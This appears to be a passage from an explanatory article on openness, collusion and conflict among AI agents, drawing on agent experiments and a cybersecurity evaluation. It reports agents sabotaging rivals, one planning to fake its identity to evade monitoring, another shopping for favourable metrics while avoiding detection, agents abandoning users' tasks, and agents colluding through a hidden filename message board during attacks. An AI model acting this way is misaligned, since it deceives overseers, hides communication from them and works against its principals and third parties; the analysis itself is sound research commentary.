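Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with conflicting instructions shows how much can depend on information that is easy to share. Three agents sabotaged one another because each had been told to rewrite the same software in a different language. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone.

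In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents explained the conflict in files or in notes attached to their code changes. This openness probably helped Claude Mythos 5, which reached a truce in 98% of runs. But Anthropic doesn't report that agents revealed their instructions before every truce, and it doesn't compare these runs with ones in which the agents couldn't communicate.

This setting also favored openness. An agent loses little by revealing that it must use the programming language Rust, because a rival can't exploit that fact the way a seller can exploit a buyer's price limit. And the agents were copies of one model, which may have helped them understand one another.

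Agents that were open about their goals still acted strategically. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to let a performance contest decide which language to use. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set. An agreement between agents can therefore go against a principal's interests, which is a reason to ask the principals before settling.

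### Openness, collusion and conflict

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that developers have to avoid three failures at once. Agents may fail to coordinate when they should, fight when they needn't, or collude when they should act independently. Training that reduces one of these problems can make another worse.

His main example of collusion is from a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, during which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents shared methods of attack on a hidden message board, which they set up using filenames in a software system they had broken into. One reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI believes an important reason the agents deferred to one another was that they had been trained to take direction from other agents.

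The best argument for openness is that secrecy causes losses even when nobody means harm. Hidden limits prevent worthwhile trades between perfectly rational parties, and Anthropic's agents sabotaged one another over a mix-up in their instructions. Making agents more resistant isn't a safe remedy, since Anthropic had to remove training against hostile agents after it contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. Openness also needn't make an agent easy to exploit, because under conditional disclosure it reveals its limits only to a counterpart that has bound itself not to misuse them.

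The best argument for resistance is that cooperation between agents can harm people who have no part in the deal. Suppose the two agents in the payoff table are rival sellers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Programs that read each other's code can then sustain a cartel that neither seller gains by leaving. Simpler software may already have had a similar effect. *Multi-Agent Risks* cites a study of German petrol stations, in which profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after the competitors adopted pricing algorithms.

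Collusion may also appear suddenly. Duclaux and colleagues, who treat mutual cooperation as a model of collusion, varied transparency, or how much eight simple programs could learn about one another, from 0 to 1. At one setting, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Language models may not have such a sharp threshold, but a designer who gradually makes agents easier to read can't count on collusion rising gradually enough to give warning.

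Whether revealing information does good therefore depends partly on who receives it. A wholesaler's agent that proves its delivery times to a shop helps both of them, while one that reveals its price floor to other wholesalers makes it easier for them to form a cartel. A marketplace can try to let sellers share information with buyers but not with each other. But the sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment needed only a public price list to collude, and customers need such a list to compare offers.
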